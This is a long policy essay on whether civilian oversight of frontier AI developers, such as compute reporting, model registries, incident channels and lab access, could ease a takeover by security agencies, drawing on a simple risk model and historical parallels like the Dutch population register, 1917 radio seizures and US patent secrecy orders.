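# Could Civilian AI Oversight Become a Tool for Security Agencies?

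## What is the objection, and which oversight systems does it concern?

Governments in the United States, the European Union and Britain have begun to oversee the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which only a few firms can make. So far they have mostly gathered information about how much computing power a company uses, which models it has, how those models do in tests and what has gone wrong with them. Civilian regulators do much of this work. They are public bodies that oversee companies under published law and have no military or intelligence mission. Security agencies are military, intelligence and domestic security bodies, such as the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign networks and defends the government's own.

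Civilian regulators and security agencies both have reason to care about frontier models, since a model that finds software flaws for a company's engineers can also find them for a spy. One objection to civilian oversight is therefore that it may make a security takeover easier. In a security takeover, decisions over AI development, release or use move from companies and civilian regulators to security agencies, whether or not ownership changes.

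### The objection

Even an honest, competent regulator that only wants to prevent accidents has to list AI developers, regularly collect data about their chips and models, and get to know people at each company who can answer questions at short notice. It may also need the right to examine models before release. All of this remains in place when the government changes. A new president, or a current one who becomes frightened, can send the same data to a security agency and have its officials call the same contacts. This is commandeering, which means turning a system built for civilian oversight to a security agency's purposes.

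A government that wants to take control of AI must first find out who has the chips, where the models are and whom to give orders to. If a regulator has already collected that information, a takeover becomes easier and therefore more likely, even if nobody planned it, because governments tend to do more of what is easy.

Critics of AI regulation usually make a broader objection. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warned that rules made in the name of safety could centralise power and reverse gains in openness that date back to the Enlightenment. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* lists military competition among the government's own incentives, along with short-sightedness and favours for special interests, and finds little reason to expect officials to do better than private actors. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the point more sharply in *The most important question nobody’s asking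 about AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, March 2026), after the Pentagon had moved to punish the AI company Anthropic for refusing some military uses of its models. He called AI safety advocates "quite naive about urging regulations that would give governments such power". He considered Anthropic especially naive, because the rules it wanted would make that kind of pressure easier to apply.

Patel's complaint is about legal powers. The objection about lists and contacts is harder to answer, because it applies even to a regulator with hardly any powers. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, described such a body in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*: the Frontier Model Division that SB 1047, a failed California bill, would have set up. Its official job would have been to receive and file documents from AI companies. Ball worried that its staff, with no catastrophe to deal with, would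 look for more to do. If they did, a security agency could give them work.

### The reply

The main reply is that a frightened government will act anyway, and will act worse if it is unprepared. Winter and Bullock (2026) make this case most fully in *Radical Optionality*. They argue that a technology with large military uses will come under some government oversight whatever anyone prefers, and that hiring experts, setting up secure channels and drafting workable rules takes years. They conclude that a government that waits until the danger is plain will overreact or blunder. In their words, "the better informed the government is, the less heavy-handed its response" will have to be.

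On this view, the alternative to prepared oversight is improvised emergency control, which officials impose in a crisis through whatever laws and contacts exist. Ball, who is skeptical of heavy regulation, illustrates this in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* with an imaginary country that has a large drug industry but no Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company releases a powerful drug, a few patients are hospitalized, and officials who have never regulated a drug ban it indefinitely. The real FDA can't do that, because the law constrains the regulator as well as the industry. Congress has listed the grounds on which the agency may refuse a drug, the agency must give its reasons in writing, and the company can appeal, ultimately to a court. Ball was writing in June 2026, just after the government had in effect taken two Anthropic models off the market without publishing its reasons.

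Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that delay has another drawback, because laws that Congress passes late, in reaction to a shock, often give the executive more power. His example is the PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001.

The case against improvised control in this reply is strong, and even people who dislike Anthropic's politics accept it. R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* quotes two advocates of light regulation, Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who expect unexplained orders to make companies slow down the release of new models. The claim that information makes a government gentler is weaker. Winter and Bullock base it largely on the general finding that agencies decide better when they know more, but a better decision needn't be a milder one. A government that knows exactly which data centres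 matter may be more tempted to seize them than one that would have to guess.

Winter and Bullock also stress that reporting rules, model tests and hiring are not "weighty substantive authorities that lend themselves to abuse", and they deliberately leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals. That reassures less than it seems to, because the US government already has the weighty authorities:

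- The Defense Production Act, a statute of 1950, lets the president make companies put national-defence orders ahead of other customers and answer questions about their industry.
- Export controls let the government forbid, or require a licence for, the transfer of sensitive technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals.
- Emergency powers are powers that existing statutes hand to the president once he declares an emergency, such as the power to block dealings with foreign parties.

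The first of these laws applies broadly, because its definition of "national defense", which the Mercatus Center sets out, includes homeland security, energy production and critical infrastructure. In a crisis, a security agency might not know where to apply such laws, and a reporting rule supplies that knowledge. The dispute depends on two empirical questions: how much the civilian systems would add to what security agencies can already find out or do, and how much they would calm a government that was about to act.

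Some people don't regard a shift towards the security agencies as a loss. Marginal Revolution's *What the recent dust-up means for AI regulation* (2026) argues that the national security establishment understands AI better than Congress does, and that the informal arrangement between government and companies had worked tolerably until the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. The investor Marc Andreessen has mocked supporters of AI oversight for turning against government control as soon as they saw some. Wiblin (2026), in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, calls that reasoning "completely wrong". He's right at least that one can consistently want a regulator that follows published rules and object when the Pentagon tries to ruin a company over a contract. The objection about commandeering is that the regulator may help the Pentagon without meaning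 to, which is a separate matter from hypocrisy.

### Four systems

Compute is the chips and processing power that AI models need, and compute reporting is a duty to tell a government about large training runs or large clusters of AI chips. The developer or the data centre's owner reports, usually once the run or cluster passes a threshold. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to require such reports, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security then drafted a rule to make them regular. Companies would also have reported the results of their safety tests and how they protected model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would want to copy. Winter and Bullock estimated that the burden amounted to about five companies each sending an email every few months. President Trump revoked the order,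 and the government dropped the rule.

A model registry is an official list of AI models or developers, with facts about each. Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model meets the threshold for "systemic risk", and the Commission publishes a list of those models. China also requires companies to file and register models.

Companies use incident channels to report AI failures, misuse or security breaches to an authority. The deadlines are short. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws up to June 2026, the EU's code of practice allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. California allows fifteen days and New York 72 hours, but both shorten the deadline to 24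 hours when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

Lab access is permission for outsiders to test a company's models or examine its work, often before release. Because testers can use the model themselves, they can learn things that the company didn't know to report.

### Who runs them now

Five oversight regimes matter most in late 2026. Two of the five bodies involved, the American and British testing centres, test models by agreement and cannot order a company to do anything, so they aren't strictly regulators.

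| Regime | Systems | Who receives the information | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Compute reporting, registry, incident channel, power to test models | AI Office of the European Commission | In force; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Incident channel, plus published safety plans | California's Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incident channel, plus published safety plans | New office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Signed December 2025; applies from January 2027 |
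| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Lab access | Commerce Department | Voluntary agreements with five developers |
| UK AI Security Institute | Lab access | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Voluntary; testing unreleased models |

The EU has the most complete set. Its heavier duties start at 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training, and the AI Office can also designate smaller models. California and New York set a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and reserve their main duties for developers with yearly revenue of at least $500 million. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above the American threshold and about fifteen between the two thresholds, though these figures are estimates. In August 2026, The Next Web reported that the European Commission had that month gained the power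 to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers.

CAISI's agreements cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. No statute obliges companies to take part, and Winter and Bullock want Congress to write the centre into law and fund it properly. By their account, the British institute has roughly ten times CAISI's funding. It shares its test results with the Americans, and the two bodies test some models together before release.

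The US federal government has the most power over frontier developers, because most of them are American, but it has the least civilian oversight in law. No federal law requires developers to report their training runs, register their models or disclose AI incidents to a civilian regulator. At the federal level, the objection is therefore mostly about systems that a future law would create. The main exception is lab access, which already exists. An executive order of June 2026 extended it to a voluntary programme in which the NSA has a role.

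### Degrees of control

A government takeover of AI labs can stop well short of ownership. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written in June 2026, describes an escalation in stages. In the first stage, visibility, the government knows what companies are doing but leaves the decisions to them, as with Biden's reporting order.

The next kind of oversight is conditional permission, under which a company needs approval before it trains or releases a model, or must limit who may use it. ControlAI, a campaign group, has proposed requiring a licence to train models with more than 10²⁵ operations. To get one, a developer would have to present detailed plans for managing risk, including how to shut down a dangerous system. The United States has no formal licence of this kind.

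At the stage of direction of operations, officials decide what the company's people and machines work on. The Cairo Review calls this stage operational integration and gives examples including secret development projects, secure sites for selected models and capacity that the government allocates. Ownership is the last stage. The US government has already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and in June 2026 President Trump showed interest in public stakes in leading AI developers. The order of the stages is only rough, because owning a few shares gives a government less control than a licence or a priority order would.

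Since 2024, writers on AI policy have used "soft nationalization" to mean government control that builds up through many separate measures while the company stays in private hands. In the 2024 version, the measures ranged from reporting large training runs, the mildest, through advance approval and licensing to a ban. The Cairo Review considers soft nationalization already under way in the United States. It expects the leading developers to end up much like defence contractors, privately owned but with security clearances, mandatory reporting and a duty to serve the government first in a crisis.

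The stages don't prove the objection that visibility is a first step toward greater control. The Cairo Review article partly supports it, arguing that Biden's order "normalized" the treatment of frontier models as national-security assets without seizing anything. But the same article lists loss of visibility among the events that could push Washington further, where officials learn too late of a big training run or can't assess it for themselves. Reporting would make that less likely. Governments also don't have to go through the stages in order. In June 2026 Washington went straight to blocking a release, with no reporting law behind it.

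### A blurred line

All this assumes that one can tell a civilian body from a security agency, which is often hard in the United States. The Commerce Department promotes trade, sets technical standards and counts the population, but it also administers export controls on national-security grounds, through the bureau that drafted the compute-reporting rule. CAISI belongs to the same department, and its agreements cover the national-security implications of new models as well as their general abilities. A developer that shows CAISI an unreleased model is therefore showing it to the department that can stop foreigners from using it. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* recounts how the government used Commerce's authority against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

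So commandeering can happen inside one department, without any transfer of files to the NSA, when officials use information from a voluntary test for a coercive purpose. Whether confidentiality rules would prevent that depends on their wording.

Leicht still thinks the line is worth defending. He argues that as long as civilian agencies take part, some political oversight survives and Congress can correct mistakes. Once the government classifies the important information, intelligence agencies can claim that only they know enough to decide, and outsiders cannot check that claim.

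## How could oversight make a takeover cheaper or less likely?

A government that wants to take over AI development needs five things. It needs information about chips, models and the people in charge of them. It needs legal authority, so that a company that refuses an order is breaking the law. It needs a technical means to halt a training run, cut off users or copy a model. It needs trained staff who can tell a dangerous model from a harmless one, and who could keep a data centre running if the company's engineers walked out. And it needs enough public acceptance that courts, legislators and employees don't undo the takeover within weeks.

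Information is the only one of the five that all four oversight systems clearly supply.

| System | Information | Legal authority | Technical control | Trained staff | Public acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute reporting | Who has large clusters or training runs | A duty to report | None | A few analysts | Makes official interest in chips routine |
| Model registry | Developers, models and contacts | None, unless release depends on listing | None | A few clerks | Makes listing routine |
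| Incident channel | What failed, where and how badly | A duty to report | None | People who can read the reports | Evidence of danger |
| Lab access | What a model can do and how its safeguards fail | None while voluntary | Use of the model, without control of it | Skilled testers | Expert findings that officials can cite |

Lab access offers a security agency the most, because it comes with experienced testers. Someone who has spent two years getting round models' safeguards is hard to replace in an emergency. Knowing who the frontier developers are is less useful, because most of them are already publicly known.

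It also matters whether an oversight system only gives officials information or also lets them give companies orders. If it only gives them information, a company can file its report and carry on whatever they think of it, without having to wait for permission or stop when told. California's incident channel only gives officials information, while the EU's AI Office can also restrict a model's access to the market.

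A registration requirement can turn into a licensing requirement. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) describes how this happened in China. Beijing began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022, and extended the requirement to public chatbots and similar services in 2023. Its designers had meant it to be a light requirement that companies would meet after launch, but regulators then began to withhold approval until a model satisfied them on safety and ideology.

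Washington didn't need a register or reporting law to block Anthropic's two models in June 2026. The Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that the warning behind the order reportedly came from Amazon's chief executive, and that Anthropic complied by switching the models off for everybody. According to War on the Rocks, the order rested on an export-control law that may not cover foreigners' use of a model hosted in America. The government also depended on Anthropic to carry out the order. Taking over a company's research would require far more staff and consent than banning two products. Still, the chance of a takeover is well above zero even without oversight, so oversight should be judged by how much it adds to that chance.

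### A simple model

Three quantities are enough to set out the disagreement:

risk = p × a × h

Here *p* is the chance, over some period such as the next ten years, of a crisis bad enough for a government to consider taking control, *a* is the chance that such a crisis leads to a successful takeover, and *h* is the harm that the takeover does. The baseline is a takeover improvised without any oversight, for which *h* is 1.

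Oversight may raise a, which is the objection, but it may also lower p, because tests and incident reports catch some faults before they become crises. It could raise or lower h. Procedural limits like those Dean Ball praises in drug law could reduce the damage, but better information could also extend control to every company and data centre.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that without oversight p is 0.30, a is 0.40 and h is 1. The risk is then 0.30 × 0.40 × 1 = 0.12. If oversight raises a to 0.55 and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 0.165, so oversight has to offset the increase by preventing crises or limiting harm. The break-even value of p is 0.12 divided by the new a × h, which is about 0.22 if h stays at 1.

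| Case | a | h | Break-even p | Share of crises oversight must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 0.40 | 1 | 0.30 | None |
| Oversight, harm unchanged | 0.55 | 1 | 0.22 | 27% |
| Oversight, procedure limits harm | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.27 | 9% |
| Oversight, control becomes more complete | 0.55 | 1.2 | 0.18 | 39% |

A regulator that prevents one crisis in five would pass easily if procedure limits the harm, but would fail if its files make control more complete. Because the terms multiply, legal limits on a takeover matter as much as accident prevention. If h fell to 0.73, oversight would break even even if it prevented no crises.

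### What the model leaves out

The model treats every takeover as harmful, but some emergency action is good. If a company had lost control of an AI model that was attacking hospitals, most people would want officials to know which data centre to shut down, so a higher value of a would be a benefit. The model also ignores the harm done by the crisis itself. If a crisis does half as much harm as a takeover, even when no takeover follows, then with h at 1, oversight needs to bring p down only to about 0.26 instead of 0.22, because avoiding each crisis prevents more harm.

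The terms may also be correlated. Suppose half of all crises are minor, with a 10% chance of leading to a takeover, and half are severe, with a 70% chance. The average is still 0.40 and the risk is still 0.12. Now suppose that oversight doesn't change those chances but prevents a third of all crises, all of them minor. The risk falls only to 0.11, because severe crises cause most of it. An incident channel could even raise p, if frightening reports make officials see a crisis where they would otherwise have noticed none.

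Finally, a state without an oversight system can build one, so part of the rise in a is only a head start. That head start matters a great deal in a three-week emergency but very little if the emergency lasts three years. Building the system may not take long, either. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, points to rules the Trump administration introduced with little fuss in January 2026, as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China. The rules came from trade policy, without any AI safety regulator, and they require chipmakers to verify who their customers are and to certify the physical security of their customers' own customers.

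### Does a lower cost make a takeover more likely?

The objection assumes that governments do more of something when it gets cheaper, which is plausible for surveillance. Bankston and Soltani's *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, a paper on GPS tracking, bases a legal idea of privacy partly on what different ways of following people cost. Dwarkesh Patel similarly estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast that having an AI model process a frame from each of America's 100 million security cameras every ten seconds would cost about $30 billion a year, and that the price was falling tenfold annually. He argued that much of this surveillance is legal and has mostly been impractical until now.

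Taking emergency powers is a bigger step than watching a camera, but there is some direct evidence on whether governments do it more when it is easier. *Why do governments call a state of emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) compared constitutions by how hard they make it to declare an emergency, based on who may declare one, who else must agree and what grounds are allowed. Where declaring was easier, governments declared more emergencies after natural disasters, but not after political turmoil. Countries with no emergency provisions in their constitutions declared emergencies more often than countries with them.

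So the assumption holds for one kind of crisis and fails for another. If an AI model knocked out a power grid, most governments would see it as something like a natural disaster. A quarrel over whether a company must serve the military looks more like political turmoil, and critics such as Patel fear this case most. A government in that position may want control so badly that the difficulty of taking it hardly matters. This evidence is only an analogy, because constitutions require votes and approvals, while an AI regulator would mainly save officials time and guesswork.

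Adding legal hurdles doesn't reliably stop governments either. During the first wave of COVID-19, some used decrees instead of declaring a formal emergency, as Bjørnskov and Voigt found in *This time is different?* (2021). Argentina's president issued some 50 emergency decrees, and India imposed a national lockdown without involving parliament. Other governments have declared emergencies unlawfully. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, counted 115 unlawful declarations out of 853, and found that these were more common where a second chamber had to approve the declaration. Most declarations were lawful, however, so governments do seem to respect legal hurdles most of the time.

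Public acceptance also matters. *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2020) found that governments in 79 countries with Western-style constitutions declared fewer states of emergency in election years, presumably because they expected the declarations to be unpopular. An AI regulator can't secure public acceptance in advance, though a run of alarming incident reports might help build it.

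The same research gives a reason to doubt that emergency control will be competent. In *Emergencies* (2021), Bjørnskov and Voigt studied natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. More people died where the constitution gave the executive more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size of the disaster. Human rights suffered more where declaring an emergency was easier. Bjørnskov and Voigt think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. These are correlations, and countries that write broad emergency powers into their constitutions may differ in other ways, but the findings make it hard to dismiss the case in which h rises to 1.2.

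### Leicht's case for sharing the power

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks security agencies will gain control over AI whatever regulators do. In *Locked Down*, published in August 2026, Leicht argues that states have always absorbed technologies that threatened their monopoly on force, and that AI is easier to lock down than most. Printing spread because no government was strong enough to stop it, and governments couldn't contain encryption software because there was little to seize. AI depends on huge data centres, nervous investors and government goodwill. A government that controls the best models can also use them to watch for anyone else who tries to train one.

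Leicht expects this to happen in small steps, many of them nominally voluntary. Companies already delay releases when officials ask, because they fear something worse. The June 2026 executive order has the NSA define which models count as sensitive, and the government gets to see those models before anyone else. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* adds that the threshold is classified and describes the order as moving decisions about access out of open politics. Leicht predicts that officials with four weeks to examine a model will find reasons to take a little longer, without ever formally blocking it. He also expects that new restrictions will typically start out too harsh, soften after protests and then stay.

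Leicht sees no way to stop this, so he wants to divide the power. He would keep civilian agencies such as CAISI involved and have Congress pass a modest law soon. He favours the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte that gives a role to independent organisations that test models. If those organisations become better at testing than the NSA, the agency can't claim that nobody else is competent. He also likes the idea of an investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after a plane crash but has no regulatory power. He wants stronger protection for whistleblowers as well.

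In the model's terms, Leicht thinks a is already high. Suppose a is 0.50 without oversight instead of 0.40, which makes the risk 0.15. Oversight that raises a to 0.55 but limits harm to 0.8 then lowers the risk to about 0.13, even if it prevents no crises.

That result depends on the safeguards working, and Leicht admits that none of them would hold against a truly hostile government. His claim that the drift is inevitable also looks too strong. By his own account, opponents delayed the June order and shortened the time it gave officials to consider new models, and Anthropic negotiated Fable 5 back onto the market. His point about timing is more convincing, because if restrictions pile up after every scare, a law two years from now will have to undo habits officials and companies have already formed.

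### The case against any gatekeeper

Libertarian critics would rather not create the powers that Leicht wants to share. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that a board licensing advanced models would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world". He expected people who craved power but couldn't get the models to seek jobs in the departments that control access to them. Howard was thinking of ambitious individuals and large companies, but a security agency could capture such a board in the same way.

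He objects to control over who may develop AI, but he accepts some disclosure requirements and would make companies report when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute objects more broadly, warning that policymakers may replace a hypothetical danger from AI with a real one, authoritarian control over computing. In the R Street Institute's *5 questions for Adam Thierer*, he described proposals for licences, limits on chips and a new agency as a "war on computation". In TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, he argued that enforcing licences would require "Orwellian" surveillance because the state would have to find everyone training a model without one. When the US government issued an order against Anthropic in 2026, Thierer blamed the company for inviting controls, but called the order a "significant escalation" in the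 centralisation of power over computing.

Patel worries that terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" are so vague that an official could use them against a model for refusing to help with mass surveillance. He concedes that governments will regulate AI somehow, and says he doesn't know how to design a regulator that wouldn't tempt a would-be despot. He would ban particular destructive uses of AI and pass laws that limit what the government itself may do with it.

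Loesel warns that the next administration will inherit any choke point this one builds. He proposes voluntary testing by CAISI instead, which needs no new law. But this would leave testing with the Commerce Department, which issued the order against Anthropic five weeks after he published his argument.

These arguments are strong against licences and powers to block a release. They apply to a duty to file reports only if the state moves from collecting information to giving orders. China did this, and the Toda Peace Institute's *When the Guardrails Come Off* gives a reason to worry about America too. It argues that the disclosure laws in California and New York can last only as long as the institutions that receive the information.

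### What supporters of oversight answer

Alexander's essay replies to critics who called chip registration a global panopticon. It defends Plan A, a proposed deal under which the United States and China would jointly regulate AI and track all AI chips. He compares the plan's rules with those for controlled drugs such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register with the government and submit to inspections. This is a nuisance for them, but hardly anyone else has lost any freedom. The police also wouldn't need to search laptops, because training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take roughly 5–10% of the world's phones and computers.

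The comparison to a Xanax factory is a good answer to the charge of Orwellian surveillance. It is a weaker answer to the worry about commandeering, because a president has much less reason to seize a Xanax factory than an AI company. Astral Codex Ten concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt only the parts of Plan A that concentrate power. For example, it could ban new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but drop the rule that companies must publish the research behind their own models.

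Wiblin illustrates his answer to the hypocrisy charge with a fire chief who is allowed to close streets for safety but closes them to collect bribes. A critic would reply that the chief can demand bribes only because somebody gave him the power to close streets.

The fullest attempt to limit a regulator's power to block AI releases comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In June 2026, two days before Washington's order against his company, he called for a regulator like the one for aviation, with mandatory outside testing and the power to block a release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he would confine that power to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that speeds up the other dangers. He also wants protection against political favouritism.

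A short list of dangers would make it harder to ban a model for criticising tariffs, one of Patel's examples. It would have done little to prevent the June order, because the government's stated concern was a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and cybersecurity is on the list. Protection against favouritism would matter more in a case like that, but the essay doesn't say what it would consist of. Amodei also recommends "laying the foundations to ramp up our response even more quickly", and the critics fear such foundations.

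## Does registering AI developers make them easier to control?

A model registry is one of the simplest starting points for AI regulation. The worry that such lists will serve whoever holds power is much older than AI, and its classic account is *Seeing Like a State* (1998) by the political scientist James C. Scott. Scott uses "legibility" to mean how far a state can see, count and identify what it wants to govern.

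### What legibility does

Early rulers knew very little about their subjects. They often couldn't tell who owned which field, what it yielded or even a person's name. Their officials took too much or too little, or relied on local guides who had their own interests.

Land surveys and fixed surnames made people easier to tax and conscript. With a cadastral map, which shows each plot of land and its owner, the treasury knows whom to bill. A fixed surname lets a clerk find the same man on the tax roll, the property deed and the conscription list. States often imposed surnames by law. Austria required Jews to take them in 1787, Napoleon did the same in 1808, and Prussia made them a condition of Jewish emancipation.

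Official categories also change what they describe, because the law treats people according to them. For example, a developer whose model is just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations has duties that it wouldn't have for a nearly identical model just below the threshold.

Scott doesn't consider legibility bad in itself. He points out that a state needs it for public welfare as much as for plunder. The US disease-control agency first identified toxic shock syndrome, Legionnaires' disease and AIDS through a network of hospitals that reported to it, which is roughly what an incident channel is supposed to do for AI. The catastrophes he studied, such as Soviet collectivization and forced resettlement in Tanzania, came from a combination of four conditions:

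1. The state has put nature and society into administrative order, using tools such as maps and registers.
2. Its leaders hold what he calls a high-modernist ideology, an uncritical faith that experts can redesign society on scientific lines.
3. The state is authoritarian, and willing and able to use its full force to carry out the design.
4. Civil society is too weak to resist, often after a war, a revolution or an economic collapse.

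He writes that "all four are necessary for a full-fledged disaster", which is partly reassuring for AI. The EU and China have registers, but the United States has no federal one. Its courts and elections still constrain the president, and AI companies can afford good lawyers.

But a security takeover could succeed without all of Scott's conditions, because he was explaining why plans to remake whole societies ended so badly. An agency that wants control of three companies' models doesn't need a grand design, since fear of a foreign rival is motive enough. It also has to overcome only a few firms rather than a whole society, and by Leicht's account those firms already delay releases when officials ask. Scott also notes that war and upheaval encourage governments to seize emergency powers while weakening the groups that might resist, so his last two conditions can occur together.

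Scott argues that information makes intervention more precise, but more precise intervention isn't necessarily milder. An order that spares a hundred harmless companies could still ruin the one it targets.

### The Dutch population register

In May 1941, under German occupation, Amsterdam's statistics office used civilian records to produce a map on which each dot stood for ten Jews. The office drew on a compulsory registration of Jews, the business registry and the exceptionally complete Dutch population register. James C. Scott uses the map to show that making a population legible to the state can be deadly, though he adds that the Nazis supplied the murderous purpose and that the same information could have helped to feed people.

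*The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) reports that the Netherlands lost a far larger share of its Jews than its neighbours did.

| Country | Jewish population | Survived | Did not survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 140,000 | 27% | 73% |
| Belgium | About 66,000 | 60% | 40% |
| France | About 320,000 | 75% | 25% |

Historians disagree about how much of this gap the register explains. Johan Blom gave most weight to the Dutch bureaucracy, which had almost complete records, identity cards that were hard to forge, and officials who carried out German orders thoroughly. Belgium and France kept poorer records, partly because people there had a tradition of evading the authorities. Pim Griffioen and Ron Zeller put more weight on how the Germans ran the deportations. In Belgium, the Germans applied so much pressure at the start that Jews rushed into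 hiding, while in the Netherlands their intimidation and deception kept the deportations running smoothly.

Croes tested the explanations against local figures. The authorities registered Jews in the same way throughout the Netherlands, but the survival rate was 52% in Enschede, 19% in Winterswijk and 13% in Assen. He concludes that registration could make persecution easier but didn't guarantee its success. Survival was lower where more of the local police were pro-German. He also thinks historians have underrated the hunt for people in hiding. The German security police and their Dutch helpers caught at least 12,000 hidden Jews, compared with at most 8,240 in Belgium, where about as many had gone into hiding.

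This refutes the idea that a Jew was doomed once registered. It doesn't settle the dispute about the gap between countries, because registration that was the same across a country could have raised the death toll everywhere without causing local differences. Antwerp is better evidence for Croes's emphasis on enforcement, because only 35% of its Jews survived, close to the Dutch rate, even though Belgium's records were poorer.

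The timing also matters for the objection about commandeering, because the occupiers compiled a list of Jews rather than simply taking over an existing one. In January 1941 they ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register by late February. About 160,000 people did, and hardly anyone refused. Copying the forms into a central card index took months, and the security police were too impatient to wait, so they also demanded lists from the municipalities. The deportations to the death camps began in July 1942. The civilian records saved the occupiers work and made false identities riskier, but the occupiers also had well over a year to collect the information those records lacked.

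Democracies have misused such records too, as the United States did with census data on Japanese Americans during the Second World War. In both cases the records helped officials find individuals, who can move, change their names or hide in ways that a company with thousands of employees and a data centre can't.

### Radio stations in 1917

American radio is a closer parallel, because the government licensed an industry and then took it over. The Radio Act of 1912 required operators of transmitters to get a licence from the Department of Commerce and Labor. Every licence had to state that in war, public peril or disaster the president could close the station or hand it to a government department, with compensation for the owner. President Wilson used this power on 6 April 1917, the day the United States entered the First World War. The Navy took over the stations it needed and the government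 shut down the others, including thousands of amateur stations.

It is uncertain whether the Navy worked from the licence lists, but they were the obvious place to look, since the Commerce Department had printed them every year and included amateurs. The Navy could hear the big commercial stations on the coast, so it would hardly have needed the lists to find them. The lists would have been more useful for finding amateurs who transmitted from home. Even there they were incomplete, because the shutdown also covered amateur receivers, which had never needed a licence.

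The wording of the licences probably mattered more than the lists. Applicants accepted the seizure clause up to five years before the government used it, so a civilian department had prepared the legal authority as well as the information. Neither the EU's list of models nor the laws in California and New York contain such a clause. But a government can also take control without a licence clause, as Wilson did when he took over the railways that December under a different law.

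### Secret patents

The US patent office, which like CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, routinely screens patent applications under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 and refers sensitive ones to defence agencies, in peacetime as well as war. USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) explains that the commissioner for patents must issue a secrecy order if the head of an interested agency thinks publication would harm national security.

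The secrecy order stops the patent from being granted and the application from being published. It lasts a year, but the defence agency can have it renewed repeatedly. An inventor can petition to have it lifted, and the civilian patent office forwards the petition to the defence agency, which decides.

Defence agencies have recently used this power much more, according to patent office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

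| Fiscal year | New secrecy orders | Of these, on private inventors | In effect at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 6,471 |

The Navy and Air Force requested 281 of the 356 new secrecy orders in 2024, and the NSA requested only two. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) noted that most of the 5,680 orders then in effect applied to inventions that the government had helped to pay for. Private inventors received about one in nine of the new orders from 2020 to 2024.

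Only a tiny share of patent applications lead to secrecy orders. The patent office receives about 600,000 applications a year, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), so roughly one in 1,700 led to an order in 2024. The article puts the number of orders at about 50 a year, which fits 2020 but is far too low for 2024. In the lawsuit it covers, Robert Stoll, a former patents commissioner, played down the office's security role, declaring that the secrecy work occupied a few dozen of some 10,000 employees.

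For more than 70 years, the civilian patent office has shown patent applications to the military, and the military has not taken over the office or the industries that file patents. That counts against the idea that every shared register leads to a takeover. But new secrecy orders rose almost eightfold in four years under the same law, and neither the patent office nor the inventors could have done much about it. If a model registry worked under the same rule, the NSA could keep a model off the market through an order that formally came from a civilian regulator.

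### How China's filing duty became a condition of release

China opened its algorithm registry in 2022 under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates and censors the internet. At first the registry covered recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in a news feed or shopping app, but only those with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Companies had to file within ten working days of starting a service, so they could launch before filing. They gave their name, the algorithm's type and use, and a report assessing its risks.

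The published filings contained almost no detail. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, cite Weibo's description of its list of popular searches, which amounted to adding up three kinds of popularity and multiplying the sum by a rate of interaction. They found in the registry's user manual that companies had to tell the CAC more in private. Companies had to name every training dataset and its source, say whether the algorithm used biometric or other personal information, and upload a security assessment, but they didn't have to hand over the code.

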